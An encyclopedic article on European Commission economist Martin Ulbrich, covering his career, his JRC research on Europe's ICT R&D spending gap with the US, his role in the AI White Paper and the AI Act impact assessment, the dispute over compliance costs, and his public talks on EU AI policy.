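# Martin Ulbrich's career and AI policy work at the European Commission

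## His posts at the Commission, according to speaker biographies

Martin Ulbrich is an economist and an official of the European Commission. He joined its artificial intelligence (AI) policy team in 2018, before the Commission proposed the EU's first general law on AI in April 2021. Conference organisers who have hosted him since then credit him with contributing to two documents that led to the proposal. The White Paper on AI, published in February 2020, was a consultation document. In the impact assessment, Commission staff compared policy options and their costs. In November 2024, almost four months after the law came into force, he was a Senior Expert in the unit of the Commission's AI Office that handles regulation and compliance.

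Ulbrich therefore worked on the same law from its early policy papers to its application, which is the main reason he is of interest. He is less of a public figure than a commissioner. The Commission issues its policy papers in its own name, and most of what is publicly known about his career comes from one-paragraph biographies on event websites.

### The Commission, the AI Office and the AI Act

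The Commission proposes EU laws and oversees their application. Most of its departments are called directorates-general (DGs). The one for digital policy is the Directorate-General for Communications Networks, Content and Technology, or DG CNECT (also written DG CONNECT). Every dated document that shows Ulbrich working on AI places him there.

The AI Office is part of DG CNECT, not a separate agency. Ulbrich (2024) described it as the department's Directorate A in *The AI Act Explained*, his slides for a talk in Brussels on 27 November 2024. It had started work that June and then had five units: excellence in AI and robotics (A1), regulation and compliance (A2), AI safety (A3), innovation and policy coordination (A4) and AI for societal good (A5). The office has since gained a sixth unit, for health and life science, and the European Commission's *European AI Office* puts its staff at more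 than 125. Agence Europe, a news agency that covers the EU institutions, reported 140 staff in June 2026, 40 of them working on AI safety. At the end of July, Fortune (2026) reported that the office was hiring another 38 people to monitor AI companies.

The law at the centre of this work is the AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which entered into force on 1 August 2024. It sorts AI systems into four levels of risk, mostly by what people use them for:

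- Unacceptable risk. The Act bans a short list of practices, among them social scoring and the untargeted scraping of facial images from the internet or CCTV to build biometric databases. Some bans have exceptions. Police may use real-time facial recognition in public places in narrowly defined cases, if a judge or an independent authority has approved it beforehand.
- High risk. The Act permits these systems but sets requirements for them. Some are components of products that EU law already regulates. Others are stand-alone systems for listed purposes, such as sorting job applications, assigning students to schools, scoring creditworthiness or deciding who is eligible for public benefits.
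- Limited risk. These systems carry duties of transparency. People must learn that they are dealing with an AI where this is not obvious, and deepfakes need a label.
- Minimal risk. The Act adds no restrictions.

The Act can place the same technique at different risk levels. It generally treats emotion recognition as high-risk, but prohibits it in workplaces and schools unless it serves medical or safety purposes.

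Most of the obligations for a high-risk system apply to the provider, the company that develops it or puts it on the market. The provider must meet requirements on matters such as data governance, human oversight and accuracy, and show that the system meets them before selling it. It must also run a quality and risk management process, monitor the system once it is in use, and register it in an EU database. The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, must use it correctly, train its employees and keep logs. Some deployers, including public bodies, may also have to assess the system's effect on fundamental rights.

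General-purpose AI models, which can serve many tasks and underlie systems such as ChatGPT, have their own rules, separate from the four levels. All providers of these models must meet some transparency requirements, and those whose models pose systemic risks must also manage those risks. The AI Office enforces the rules for general-purpose models, while national authorities supervise AI systems. An AI Board of member-state representatives coordinates between them. According to the European Commission, the office can evaluate models, demand information from their providers and impose sanctions.

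The Act takes effect in stages. The bans took effect in February 2025, and the rules for general-purpose models followed in August 2025. The high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026 and August 2027, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them.

### From transport policy to digital economics

Four organisations have posted biographies of Ulbrich. The earliest with a known date is from Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, which posted it for an event on AI regulation and industrial policy on 22 April 2021, the day after the Commission proposed the AI Act. RGC, a conference in Greece, posted another in 2023, and the European Digital Innovation Hubs Network posted one for the Brussels talk of November 2024. The biography from ITAPA, a Slovak conference, is undated.

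All four biographies describe Ulbrich as an economist by training who has long worked on digital issues at the Commission and who moved to AI in 2018. All four also mention earlier work in its transport and industrial policy departments, but none gives the years, his position in those departments, or which came first.

His time at the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's in-house science service, is the only part of his career before 2018 with dates from outside sources. According to Bruegel, he analysed research in information and communication technology across the EU there. His name is on two JRC reports on that subject, *Mapping R&D Investment by the European ICT Business Sector* (Lindmark, Turlea and Ulbrich, 2008) and *The 2009 Report on R&D in ICT in the European Union* (Turlea, Lindmark and colleagues, 2009). The 2008 report came out of a study that the JRC's institute in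 Seville led in 2006 and 2007. The name, employer and subject all match, so there is little doubt that the researcher and the later AI official are the same person. The reports show that he did this work in the second half of the 2000s, but not when he arrived in Seville or when he left.

Before he moved to AI, he worked on the economics of networks, geoblocking, and the effect of digitisation on the labour market. "Economics of networks" could refer to telecoms networks or to the way some services gain value as more people join them; no biography explains which. Geoblocking is the practice of refusing online customers or redirecting them to another site because of the country they are in. The EU adopted a regulation against unjustified geoblocking in 2018, the year he changed teams, so the timing would fit work on that law, but no organiser connects him with it by name.

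### Where the biographies differ

| Biography | Date | Title | Subjects before 2018, in the order given | JRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bruegel | April 2021 | Policy officer, DG CONNECT | Labour market "most recently"; before that geoblocking and the economics of networks | Yes |
| RGC | 2023 | Senior Expert, Artificial Intelligence, Policy development & Coordination, DG CNECT | "Most recently" the economics of networks, geoblocking and labour markets | No |
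| ITAPA | Undated | Senior Expert, DG Communication Networks, Content and Technology | As RGC | No |
| European Digital Innovation Hubs Network | November 2024 | None in the biography; Senior Expert, CNECT.A.2, in the slides | As Bruegel | Yes |

The four biographies amount to two texts. The network's 2024 version repeats Bruegel's 2021 version almost word for word, and ITAPA's repeats RGC's. The two texts also share whole phrases. Organisers in Brussels, Greece and Slovakia are unlikely to have chosen the same wording independently, so the material probably came from Ulbrich or his office, as speaker biographies usually do. That makes it well informed, but the biographies do not independently confirm one another.

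The disagreement over his earlier subjects is probably smaller than it looks. Bruegel's text gives a clear sequence, in which he worked on the labour market last. RGC's lists the same three subjects in reverse, after the words "most recently". The two accounts conflict if those words apply only to the first subject, but if they cover all three, the list may run from earliest to latest and agree with Bruegel's. Bruegel's text is more explicit, and the network used it again in 2024, so he more likely came to AI from work on digitisation and jobs.

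The RGC and ITAPA biographies seem to leave out his research post at the JRC for length, since their final sentence is shorter and keeps the industrial policy and transport departments. Bruegel's biography lists places where he worked "among others", so he may have held further posts that no biography includes.

His biographies describe him as having spent "more than twenty years" at the Commission on digital issues, which gives only a rough idea of when he joined. If the description was accurate in April 2021, he had started such work by the spring of 2001. The same words appear in 2023 and in November 2024, when on their own they would allow a start as late as 2004. Nobody updated the figure, and it may already have been out of date in 2021. It also counts only his years on digital issues, so if he began in transport policy on work unrelated to computers, he joined earlier still.

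In November 2024, when the AI Act was already in force, the network still introduced him as "working on the AI Regulatory Framework", a description that suited the spring of 2021. ITAPA's text describes the Act as a proposal, so it probably predates the law's adoption in 2024. The Slovak event itself may have taken place later, since organisers evidently reuse these texts for years.

### On the AI team, from 2018

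Only the biographies support the 2018 date. The earliest dated record of him in the job is *Artificial intelligence* (Ulbrich, 2019), a set of slides dated 6 June 2019 that he presented for DG CNECT on the Commission's approach to AI. The title slide shows his name and department but no job title, so it confirms only that he was speaking for the Commission on AI by mid-2019.

Speaker biographies list Ulbrich, an economist, as a policy officer in April 2021 and as a Senior Expert by 2023. The later title suggests seniority, but no organiser explains whether it came with a promotion or different duties. There is no sign that he managed the team. The head of unit was Kilian Gross, who also led the legal team on the proposed European Chips Act.

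The name of his unit changed as well. In 2023 RGC placed him in AI policy development and coordination, and by November 2024 he was in CNECT.A.2, regulation and compliance. The unit was probably renamed, although he could have moved between teams, since the AI Office had a different unit with "policy coordination" in its name. EBRAINS's *Kilian Gross*, a speaker biography from a European research infrastructure for brain science, describes Gross as head of A/2 under its newer name. It credits him and his team with drafting the AI Act proposal, following the negotiations until adoption and starting on implementation. The proposal is three years older than the AI Office, so the team seems to have existed before the name. If so, Ulbrich stayed in the same unit while its work shifted from writing the law to applying it. However, the biography does not list the team's members or establish Ulbrich's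 own share in the drafting.

Ulbrich's last documented post is Senior Expert in CNECT.A.2, as listed in the agenda and on the title slide of the talk of 27 November 2024. The AI Office has since added staff and another unit, and Gross has left to run the Commission's work on quantum technology and chips. The office's public page lists units and advisory posts without naming the people in them, so Ulbrich's absence from it does not indicate that he has left. He may still hold the post, but no source dated 2025 or 2026 confirms it.

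## Research on Europe's spending on digital technology

At the JRC, Ulbrich studied how much Europe's technology companies spent on research and why they spent about half the American total. Unlike the Commission's policy papers, the two reports from this work carry his name, so they are the best evidence of his own analysis.

The 2008 report by Lindmark and colleagues lists its three authors, Sven Lindmark, Geomina Turlea and Ulbrich, alphabetically and credits no chapter to an individual. The 2009 report by Turlea and colleagues lists Ulbrich fifth of eight authors and also doesn't show who did what. The 2008 report is therefore the better guide to his thinking, although none of its findings can be shown to be his alone.

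He and Turlea also edited *The Internationalisation of European ICT Activities* (2007), by Dachs, Dunnewijk and seven other outside researchers. The next annual report, *The 2010 report on R&D in ICT in the European Union* by Turlea, Nepelski and colleagues (2010), no longer lists him as an author.

### What the researchers counted

The Commission's department for the information society, the predecessor of DG CNECT, requested the 2008 report. EU leaders had set a target of spending 3% of GDP on research and development (R&D), and the department wanted to know what part information and communication technology (ICT) played in reaching it. The existing figures were incomplete and inconsistent.

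Lindmark and colleagues used the standard international definitions. R&D is systematic creative work that adds to the stock of knowledge or finds new uses for it. Business R&D spending covers all the R&D that companies carry out in a country, whoever pays for it. The ICT sector consists of companies whose main business is one of the following:

- making computers, electronic components, telecom and multimedia equipment, or measuring instruments
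- providing telecom services, software or computer services

A carmaker's work on electronics does not count, because the company belongs to a different sector.

R&D intensity is R&D spending relative to the size of the sector or company doing the spending. Both reports divide a sector's R&D spending within a country by its value added, which is roughly its wages plus its profits, and a company's R&D spending by its sales.

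The national figures in the 2008 report run to 2004 and cover the 25 countries then in the EU, with the United States for comparison. They came from Eurostat, the OECD and national statistical offices, and the researchers estimated the missing values.

### The gap with the United States

In 2004 the ICT sector spent €32.8 billion on R&D in the EU and €61 billion in the US, after adjustment for price levels. This was 0.31% of GDP in the EU and 0.65% in the US. ICT was the sector that invested the most in research in the EU, with 26% of all business R&D, but it accounted for about half of the gap in business R&D between the EU (1.19% of GDP) and the US (1.88%).

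To explain the difference, Lindmark and colleagues split each figure into two factors:

ICT R&D ÷ GDP = (ICT value added ÷ GDP) × (ICT R&D ÷ ICT value added)

Multiplying the ICT sector's size by its R&D intensity gives 5.0% × 6.2% = 0.31% for the EU and 6.2% × 10.4%, or about 0.65%, for the US. The paper attributed 36% of the gap to the smaller size of Europe's ICT sector and 64% to its lower R&D intensity.

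Intensity explains more of the gap than size does, but the exact split depends on a convention. If the EU's ICT sector had been as large as the American one but kept its own intensity, the EU would have spent 0.38% of GDP, closing about 0.07 percentage points of the gap. If the sector had kept its own size but matched American intensity, the EU would have spent 0.52%, closing 0.21 points. The remaining 0.05 points disappear only if both factors rise, so they could be assigned to either. The formula in the report's footnote assigns them to intensity, which with the rounded figures gives 22% for size and 78% for intensity. Assigning them to size gives 37% and 63%, which is close to the published result, so the published split was probably calculated that way.

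No single part of the sector explained its smaller size. The lower intensity came from IT equipment, measuring instruments, and computer services and software. IT equipment had the widest gap, with an intensity above 50% in the US and below 20% in the EU, but the industry is so small that the other two contributed more to the overall difference.

### Why company accounts give different totals

The researchers then repeated the comparison with company accounts and got a different result. They used the EU Industrial R&D Investment Scoreboard, the Commission's list of the world's largest corporate R&D investors. They kept the 338 largest, so that European and foreign companies were of similar size, and added a few missing ones such as AT&T and Verizon.

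National statistics record R&D in the country where it takes place, while the Scoreboard assigns all of a company's R&D to the country of its headquarters. A Dutch company's research in China therefore counts as European in the Scoreboard. The table compares the two measures, using figures from Lindmark and colleagues.

| Part of the ICT sector | R&D carried out in the EU, 2004 (€ billion) | R&D by EU-based companies worldwide, 2005 (€ billion) | R&D as a share of value added in the EU, 2004 |
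|---|---|---|---|
| IT equipment | 2.3 | 0.3 | 18.8% |
| IT components | 4.4 | 4.0 | 25.2% |
| Telecom equipment | 8.5 | 9.1 | 42.5% |
| Multimedia equipment | 0.9 | 2.4 | 11.6% |
| Measuring instruments | 5.4 | No data | 21.4% |
| Telecom services | 3.0 | 3.8 | 1.7% |
| Computer services and software | 7.1 | 2.6 | 3.8% |

Location explains only some of the differences. The authors thought that foreign-owned companies probably did most of the IT equipment research in Europe. Many software companies are too small to be included in the Scoreboard. Nearly all of the €2.4 billion for multimedia equipment is Philips's R&D, which includes its work on lighting and medical equipment because the Scoreboard assigns all of a company's R&D to one industry.

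National statistics include research that a company does under contract for a government or another customer, while the Scoreboard counts only research the company funds itself.

In the company data, European and American companies in the same line of business spent similar shares of their sales on R&D. Europe's average was lower (5.0% against 7.4% in 2005) because more of its large ICT companies were telecom operators, which do little research wherever they are based.

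### The offshoring hypothesis

Lindmark and colleagues suggested that both results could be true if American companies had moved much of their production abroad but kept most of their research at home, while European companies had kept most of both at home. They gave the example of an American company that makes two thirds of its products abroad but does only a third of its research there. Its R&D intensity in the US is twice that of the company as a whole, because a third of its production and two thirds of its research remain there.

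The paper presented this as a working hypothesis, and its evidence for the American side was largely anecdotal. The study that Ulbrich had co-edited supports the hypothesis only in part. Dachs and colleagues found that European ICT companies still did most of their R&D at home or elsewhere in the EU, which is consistent with it. But they also found that European production of standardised goods had been moving abroad, which should have raised Europe's measured intensity too and would make the contrast with the US one of degree.

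The authors recognised that the hypothesis also casts doubt on R&D intensity as a policy target, since a country could raise its R&D intensity by losing factories. Something similar had already happened in Sweden, where R&D in telecom and multimedia equipment reached 145% of value added because value added collapsed after the dotcom crash, not because research surged.

### What the 2008 report recommended

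If European companies already spent about as much on research as their direct competitors, urging them to spend more would not close the gap. Lindmark and colleagues concluded that Europe mainly lacked large international companies in computing, software and measuring instruments. They had also found that intensity mattered more than size, but they suspected that the intensity gap resulted partly from how large American companies spread their work across countries.

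They concluded that research policy could not solve the problem by itself. They thought R&D support could help small companies that might grow, but that growth also depended on labour and product market rules, education, tax and infrastructure. Even then, they expected the first results only after about ten years, and the real impact after 20 or 30.

Attracting foreign companies' laboratories would work faster. The authors welcomed the well-paid jobs and the spread of knowledge this would bring, but did not think it would make Europe's own ICT industry much more competitive.

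### The wider comparison in 2009

The following year's report was the first in an annual series called PREDICT (Prospective Insights on R&D in ICT). Turlea and colleagues extended the national data to 2005 and to all 27 countries then in the EU, and added data on other economies, public funding, research jobs and patents.

| Economy, 2005 | ICT business R&D as a share of GDP | Size of ICT sector (share of GDP) | R&D intensity (share of value added) |
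|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 1.25% | 10.4% | 12.0% |
| Japan | 0.82% | 7.4% | 11.1% |
| United States | 0.61% | 6.1% | 9.9% |
| EU | 0.31% | 4.9% | 6.2% |
| Australia | 0.17% | 4.4% | 3.8% |

The EU's ICT sector spent €33.7 billion on R&D, while the US sector spent €64.1 billion. Turlea and colleagues attributed a third of the gap relative to GDP to the sector's size and two thirds to its R&D intensity, much as in the earlier report. ICT accounted for 46% of the EU's overall business R&D gap with the US and 83% of its gap with South Korea. Relative to GDP, South Korea's ICT sector alone spent more on R&D than all business sectors in the EU combined.

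ICT seemed to account for even more of the spending gap in the company data, which covered 473 ICT companies from 2003 to 2006. American ICT companies outspent European ones by €37 billion in 2006. The gap across all industries was only €33 billion, so large European companies outside ICT slightly outspent their American counterparts. The American ICT companies also included young, fast-growing ones such as Google, then ten years old, which had few equivalents in Europe.

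From 2001 to 2005, the EU's total ICT research spending fell slightly after inflation, but spending in computer services and software rose by 40%, and the number of researchers there rose by about 60%. Turlea and colleagues thought that if the trend continued, this subsector could spend more on research than any other in the ICT sector within five years.

The estimates of public funding were new, and they were the least reliable of the main figures. The researchers estimated government support for ICT research at €4.5 billion in the EU and €10.6 billion in the US. Government budgets do not list ICT separately, so they had to estimate its share of broad categories such as defence and industrial technology, often using expert interviews. They presented the results as orders of magnitude. The figures exclude tax breaks, and the US figure also excludes spending by individual states.

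The chapter on patents uses a method that co-author Lucio Picci set out in a separate paper, so it is probably the part of the report to which Ulbrich contributed least.

### Limits of the data

Official statistics had many gaps. Malta and Luxembourg published no figures for ICT research, and many countries kept telecom data confidential because so few companies were involved. The researchers estimated the missing figures from trends in total R&D, value added and employment.

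The two reports are also not fully comparable because Turlea and colleagues adjusted for price differences within the EU, while Lindmark and colleagues had not. The adjustment alone roughly doubled the newer member states' share, to 2% of the EU total.

Both teams stressed above all that their figures left out ICT research in other industries, such as cars and aircraft. Europe has many large manufacturers and a comparatively small ICT sector, so the figures may understate its position. Turlea and colleagues cited an OECD estimate that in a handful of countries this research came to as much as a third of the ICT sector's own. Adding a third to the EU's €33.7 billion would give about €45 billion, still far below the American €64.1 billion, which also excludes such research. The omission may therefore exaggerate the gap but cannot explain most of it.

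## The White Paper on AI and the AI Act's impact assessment

According to his Bruegel biography, Ulbrich helped draft the White Paper. His RGC biography adds that he helped draft the impact assessment. The White Paper and the impact assessment were written collectively and name no authors, so no passage can be attributed to him.

CEPS, a Brussels think tank, and the consultancies ICF and Wavestone carried out a study for the impact assessment. *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo et al., 2021) reviews the risks of AI, compares other countries' rules, analyses responses to the White Paper and estimates what the new law would cost companies. The imprint names Ulbrich as the Commission contact. The contact is normally the official who deals with the contractors, so he probably followed the work closely, but a legal notice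 attributes the views in the study to its authors alone.

The imprint also lists him in a unit for robotics and AI innovation, whereas RGC listed him in the policy unit in 2023. This makes it less likely that he worked on AI in the same unit throughout, although the Commission may have reorganised its units.

None of his biographies mentions a role in the later negotiations with the European Parliament and the Council, but they all use text that seems to have been written before those talks ended.

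### From risky sectors to listed uses

The White Paper of 19 February 2020 proposed treating an AI application as high-risk if it belonged to a sector where significant risks were likely and the particular use was also risky. A few uses would count as high-risk in any sector, notably recruitment and remote biometric identification (recognising people at a distance, for example by their faces).

The European Parliament later proposed a similar test, with a list of sectors that included education, healthcare, defence and banking. Commission staff dropped the idea, arguing in the impact assessment that broad sectors are little help in finding risky uses. For example, document management in the justice system is low-risk even though the sector is not, and a sector that looks harmless can contain a dangerous application.

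The April 2021 proposal instead gave two ways for a system to be high-risk:

- It is a safety component of a product that an outside body must already check under EU safety law. This covers some machinery, toys and medical devices, among other things. According to the European Commission's *Gesetz über künstliche Intelligenz* (2021), the German text of the proposal, the law would not apply directly to cars and aircraft, but future rules for them would have to take its requirements into account.
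- Its intended use is on a list annexed to the law, which the Commission could later amend.

Staff drew up the list by starting with 132 use cases from a draft international standards report and adding others from the Parliament and the public consultation. They screened these against ten criteria, such as how serious the harm could be, whether people could opt out and whether the outcome was reversible. Recruitment, which the White Paper had treated as an exception, became an ordinary entry on the list. Staff left out several uses the Parliament had listed, including algorithmic trading and election campaigns, mostly because they thought other laws or proposals already dealt with them.

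The impact assessment acknowledged that representative data on harm from AI was scarce, so the selection of high-risk uses depended partly on judgement. It also considered letting each provider assess its own system against general criteria. That might have caught uses missing from the list, but companies would have had to work out for themselves whether the law applied to them.

### The five policy options

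In July 2020 the Commission outlined four options, from the status quo to binding criteria for all AI, according to Agence Europe's *Commission publishes initial impact assessment on artificial intelligence* (2020). The full impact assessment compared five options with a baseline of no new EU law specific to AI. The costs below are its maximum estimates for 2025.

| Option | What it would do | Cost of meeting the requirements | Cost of verification |
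|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Create a voluntary label for trustworthy AI | €0 to €3 billion, depending on take-up | None |
| 2 | Regulate particular uses one at a time | No estimate | No estimate |
| 3 | Set binding requirements for high-risk AI in a single law | €100 million to €500 million | About €100 million |
| 3+ | Add voluntary codes of conduct for other AI to option 3 | As option 3, and up to €3 billion with voluntary costs | Slightly above €100 million |
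| 4 | Set the same binding requirements for all AI | About €3 billion | €1 billion to €3 billion |

A company that signed up for the voluntary label would have to meet requirements on data, documentation, information for users, human oversight, and accuracy and robustness. National authorities could fine it for false claims. But the makers of the riskiest systems could choose not to sign up, so staff rated the label no better than the baseline at protecting safety and fundamental rights.

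Separate laws for different uses of AI could be tailored closely to each use. Staff thought such laws would probably limit the risks they covered better than a general law could. However, legislators would tend to act only after concerns had emerged, and a system that fell under several laws might be subject to inconsistent requirements.

A single law would make the label's five requirements binding on high-risk AI systems, ban a few practices, and require disclosure for some other systems. Staff considered further bans that campaign groups had requested, such as one on predictive policing, but concluded that the requirements for high-risk systems would be enough.

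The codes of conduct in option 3+ were for systems outside the high-risk category. Staff reasoned that risk is a matter of degree, so a system just below the threshold might still benefit from similar precautions.

The European Commission chose option 3+, although staff rated binding rules for all AI higher on safety, fundamental rights and enforcement. They rejected such rules as disproportionate because most of the extra cost would fall on systems that pose little risk. The case for adding the codes to option 3 was weaker. Staff expected the codes to build trust and so help the single market, but companies would write them themselves and the Commission would neither approve nor enforce them.

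In the White Paper consultation, 42.5% of respondents favoured limiting the requirements to high-risk AI and 30.6% were doubtful. Small and medium-sized companies favoured the limit by 51% to 21%, but more civil society organisations opposed it than supported it.

Staff made a similar compromise over who should check the systems. They acknowledged that outside assessors would protect fundamental rights better than companies' internal checks, but reserved outside assessment for regulated products and remote biometric identification, partly because expertise in auditing AI was only beginning to develop. They also rejected a separate fundamental rights assessment by organisations using high-risk AI, arguing that data protection law already required something similar. The final Act does require some of these organisations to carry one out.

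### The cost of one high-risk system

The cost figures came from the study for which Ulbrich was the contact. Renda and colleagues estimated how much working time each requirement would take and multiplied it by an hourly wage. They did this for an average AI system, which they assumed would cost €170,000 to develop.

| Requirement | Maximum cost per system | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Data | €2,763 | Provider |
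| Documentation and traceability | €4,390 | Provider |
| Information for users | €3,627 | Provider |
| Accuracy and robustness | €10,733 | Provider, if it does not already ensure them |
| Human oversight | €7,764 | User, as a running cost |

The first three items add up to €10,780. Commission staff assumed companies would do about a third of this work anyway, and put the additional cost at €6,000 to €7,000. They left out accuracy and robustness because any provider has to make sure its product works.

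If the provider can check the system itself, the total is 3.5% to 4.1% of the development cost. If an outside body has to review the documentation, that adds €3,000 to €7,500 and brings the total to €9,000 to €14,500, or 5.3% to 8.5%. The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2021) rounds the shares up, to as much as 4–5% for compliance and another 2–5% for verification. The user would pay a further €5,000 to €8,000 a year for human oversight where the system needs it.

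To extend the compliance cost estimate from one system to the whole economy, staff took the highest forecast for AI investment in the EU in 2025, €65 billion, and assumed that 5% to 15% of AI applications would be high-risk. Compliance costs of 4–5% of the investment in those applications come to between €130 million and €490 million, which staff rounded to €100 million to €500 million.

The 5–15% share is the weakest step. Staff based it on the reasoning that high-risk uses would be exceptional, not on a count of applications, and noted that legislators had yet to settle the list of high-risk uses. If the true share were 30%, the top of the range would double to about €1 billion.

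### What the Regulatory Scrutiny Board objected to

Before the Commission can propose a major law, its Regulatory Scrutiny Board reviews the impact assessment. The Board received the draft on 18 November 2020, discussed it on 16 December and gave a negative opinion, so DG CNECT had to revise and resubmit the draft. The European Commission's *Regulatory Scrutiny Board Opinion* (2021) contains both this opinion and the one that followed.

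The Board had three main objections. The draft did not explain how the law would fit with planned rules on liability for damage caused by AI. It concentrated on the legal form of the options instead of their content, and did not explain why it discarded some alternatives. It also did not show how large the costs would be for the regulated systems, or whether those costs could keep small companies out of the market. The Board also asked for a stronger justification of the bans and the high-risk list, a more balanced account of stakeholders' views, and indicators of success.

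DG CNECT resubmitted the document on 23 February 2021, and the Board's second opinion, dated 22 March, was positive. The Board noted "substantial changes and significant improvements", especially in the content of the options and the links with other initiatives. The published version has material on most of the points the Board had raised, including a table of rejected alternatives, a timetable for the liability rules and a list of indicators.

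In its second opinion, the Board found that the draft still did not justify its cost levels or give their sources, and asked for an explanation of where and why they differed from the supporting study. The Commission published the final version a month later. Its main text cites the study's cost chapter as the source and describes the method, but does not go through the differences item by item.

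The final version of the impact assessment acknowledges that support measures such as free advice would not completely offset the costs for small companies, and that whether some firms stayed out of a market would depend on the competition there. It puts the average annual value added of a company with fewer than ten employees at €69,000. Compliance for a single high-risk system would cost €6,000 to €7,000, about a tenth of that.

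After the second opinion, the estimate of full-time staff that public authorities would need at EU level also rose, from five in the draft to ten in the published version. Both figures are far below the AI Office's current staff numbers, although the estimate did not cover work on general-purpose models.

### The dispute over the €31 billion estimate

In July 2021 the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank within the US-based Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), published a far higher estimate. In *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?*, Mueller (2021) calculated that the law would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and reduce AI investment by almost 20%. Mueller said in the accompanying press release, *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, that a small or mid-sized company that deployed a high-risk system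 would pay up to €400,000.

Tech Monitor reported that the Commission dismissed the €31 billion estimate as "flawed", while the think tank stood by it. In a reply that September, CEPS (2021) pointed out that the think tank had based its figures on the CEPS study.

The total can be reproduced from figures in the impact assessment. The five cost items add up to €29,277, or 17% of the €170,000 development cost. The higher of the assessment's two market forecasts puts AI investment in the EU at €182 billion for 2021 to 2025, and 17% of that is €31 billion. This is so close to the total that Mueller probably used much the same calculation. If so, the estimate rests on the assumptions that all AI investment is high-risk and that no company already does any of the required work. With the Commission's 5–15% high-risk share, the same method gives about €1.5 billion to €4.6 billion over the five years.

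According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), Mueller's €400,000 figure included the cost of a quality management system, the set of procedures a company uses to control and document its work. Setting one up can cost hundreds of thousands of euros. Commission staff replied that most companies making AI systems already had one, so including the cost would be "misleading".

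Mueller had a better case on quality management systems. The impact assessment gives reasons to expect that makers of regulated products and remote biometric identification already have them. But every provider of high-risk AI would need one, including a small company selling recruitment software, which might have to start from nothing. For that company, €6,000 to €7,000 could be a serious underestimate. Each company would need only one quality management system, though, so the cost would not rise in proportion to the number of AI systems it sold.

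Mueller also said the debate depended on what fraction of AI systems would count as high-risk, the number the Commission had the least evidence for. Some critics of the official figures did not oppose the law. *What costs should we expect from the EU’s AI Act?*, by Haataja and Bryson, mostly explains and criticises the Commission's analysis, while describing the Center for Data Innovation as a US lobbyist.

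The industry association DIGITALEUROPE put the cost of complying with the AI Act at €3.3 billion a year in *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, a March 2026 opinion piece in The Parliament Magazine. That is more than six times the top of the Commission's range for compliance, but the final Act also covers general-purpose models, and the association represents companies that have to comply. The high-risk rules have not taken effect yet, so none of the estimates can be checked against actual spending under them.

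## How he has presented EU AI policy in public

Two sets of Ulbrich's slides are public. He showed the first in June 2019, before the Commission proposed an AI law, and the second in November 2024, when the AI Act was in force. Both give the Commission's position. He spoke more freely in an online debate in June 2020, and its transcript is the fullest record of his own words.

### Insurers and trade unions, June 2019

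In 2019, Ulbrich spoke to a working group of the EU's social dialogue committee for insurance, where employers' associations and trade unions discuss their industry. According to the European Commission's *Minutes of the working group meeting* (2019), the group was considering a joint declaration on AI. Just before Ulbrich spoke, members heard about Norwegian research that raised the prospect of job cuts.

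His slides named three challenges: ensuring a strong European presence in AI, taking its effects on society into account, and addressing ethics. They then listed five actions:

1. increase investment
2. form partnerships to attract more of it
3. train, retain and attract skilled people
4. create a European data space
5. respect ethical principles

None of the five was a new law. The minutes mention an "appropriate ethical and legal framework" as part of the strategy, but their summary of his talk is mostly about funding, skills and keeping AI researchers from leaving for the United States.

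Ulbrich put AI investment in 2018–2020 at €1.7 billion. For the following years he presented Digital Europe, a proposed €9.2 billion programme with €2.5 billion for AI and the rest for supercomputing, cybersecurity, digital skills and interoperability.

Two other figures in the minutes are probably wrong. The minutes put proposed EU funding for AI in 2021–2027 at €1 billion, which is less than Digital Europe's share alone. They also give a target of €20 billion in public and private investment over the next decade. Later that month Commissioner Mariya Gabriel proposed €20 billion a year, according to *The Ethics Guidelines*, a report by FERMA, the European federation of risk managers. The note-taker probably left out "a year" both times.

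The meeting's chair, from the trade union federation UNI Europa, questioned whether the Commission was serious about involving unions. The Commission's expert group on digital change and the labour market had only one workers' representative. Ulbrich replied that unions were important and that the Commission was reaching out to as many stakeholders as possible, but he did not address the group's membership. UNI Europa was still dissatisfied eight months later. In *Commission’s AI policy*, Roethig (2020) welcomed the White Paper but objected that it did not reflect the importance of social dialogue in designing and using AI.

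### The White Paper debate, June 2020

On 12 June 2020, two days before the White Paper consultation closed, Ulbrich joined an online session of EuroDIG, a European forum on internet governance. EuroDIG's *Fighting COVID19 with AI* (2020) includes a transcript made from live captions, so the wording is approximate. One answer listed under his name, about labels for Danish companies, evidently came from another panellist, Mikael Jensen.

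The page also has a biography that gives dates missing from his other biographies. He joined the Commission in 1995 and had worked on digital affairs since 1997. The "more than twenty years" in the other biographies was therefore correct in 2021, and by November 2024 he had worked in the field for about 27 years.

Ulbrich said that the Commission's president had announced a regulation within 100 days, but that the subject had proved too complicated to settle without wide consultation. Even then he spoke of a law as something that might or might not follow. He summed up the White Paper's attitude to AI as "a very strong yes but".

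He defended its two-part test of risky sector and risky use, arguing that AI used to allocate staff parking spaces did not need regulation just because the staff worked in a hospital. He wanted most companies, especially small ones, to be certain that the rules would not affect them. The list of uses that later replaced the test served the same purpose.

An audience member who found the discussion too abstract asked for an example of AI that was helping against COVID-19. Ulbrich described software that diagnosed the disease from CT scans. Its developers had trained it on Chinese data, the first available, and European hospitals had used it without the usual months or years of testing. He thought it was probably better than nothing, though not as good as it would become with more data. He considered medical AI clearly high-risk but thought that waiting for a perfect system could also do harm.

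The moderator then asked whether some uses should require AI that can explain its decisions. Sebastian Hallensleben, who worked on AI ethics at the German engineering association VDE, gave the example of bail. A judge has to explain why a particular person must stay in jail, and a system that is right on average cannot do that. Ulbrich agreed about such cases but not about every use of AI. He expected most people to choose a medical system that was right 99% of the time but could not explain itself over one that could explain itself but was right 90% of the time.

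He also warned against concentrating on bias in AI for criminal justice. If developers eventually removed the discrimination, people who had objected only to that might find they had accepted the technology without asking whether a database should help decide if someone spends four years in prison or six. This is the clearest example of him making his own argument rather than explaining the White Paper.

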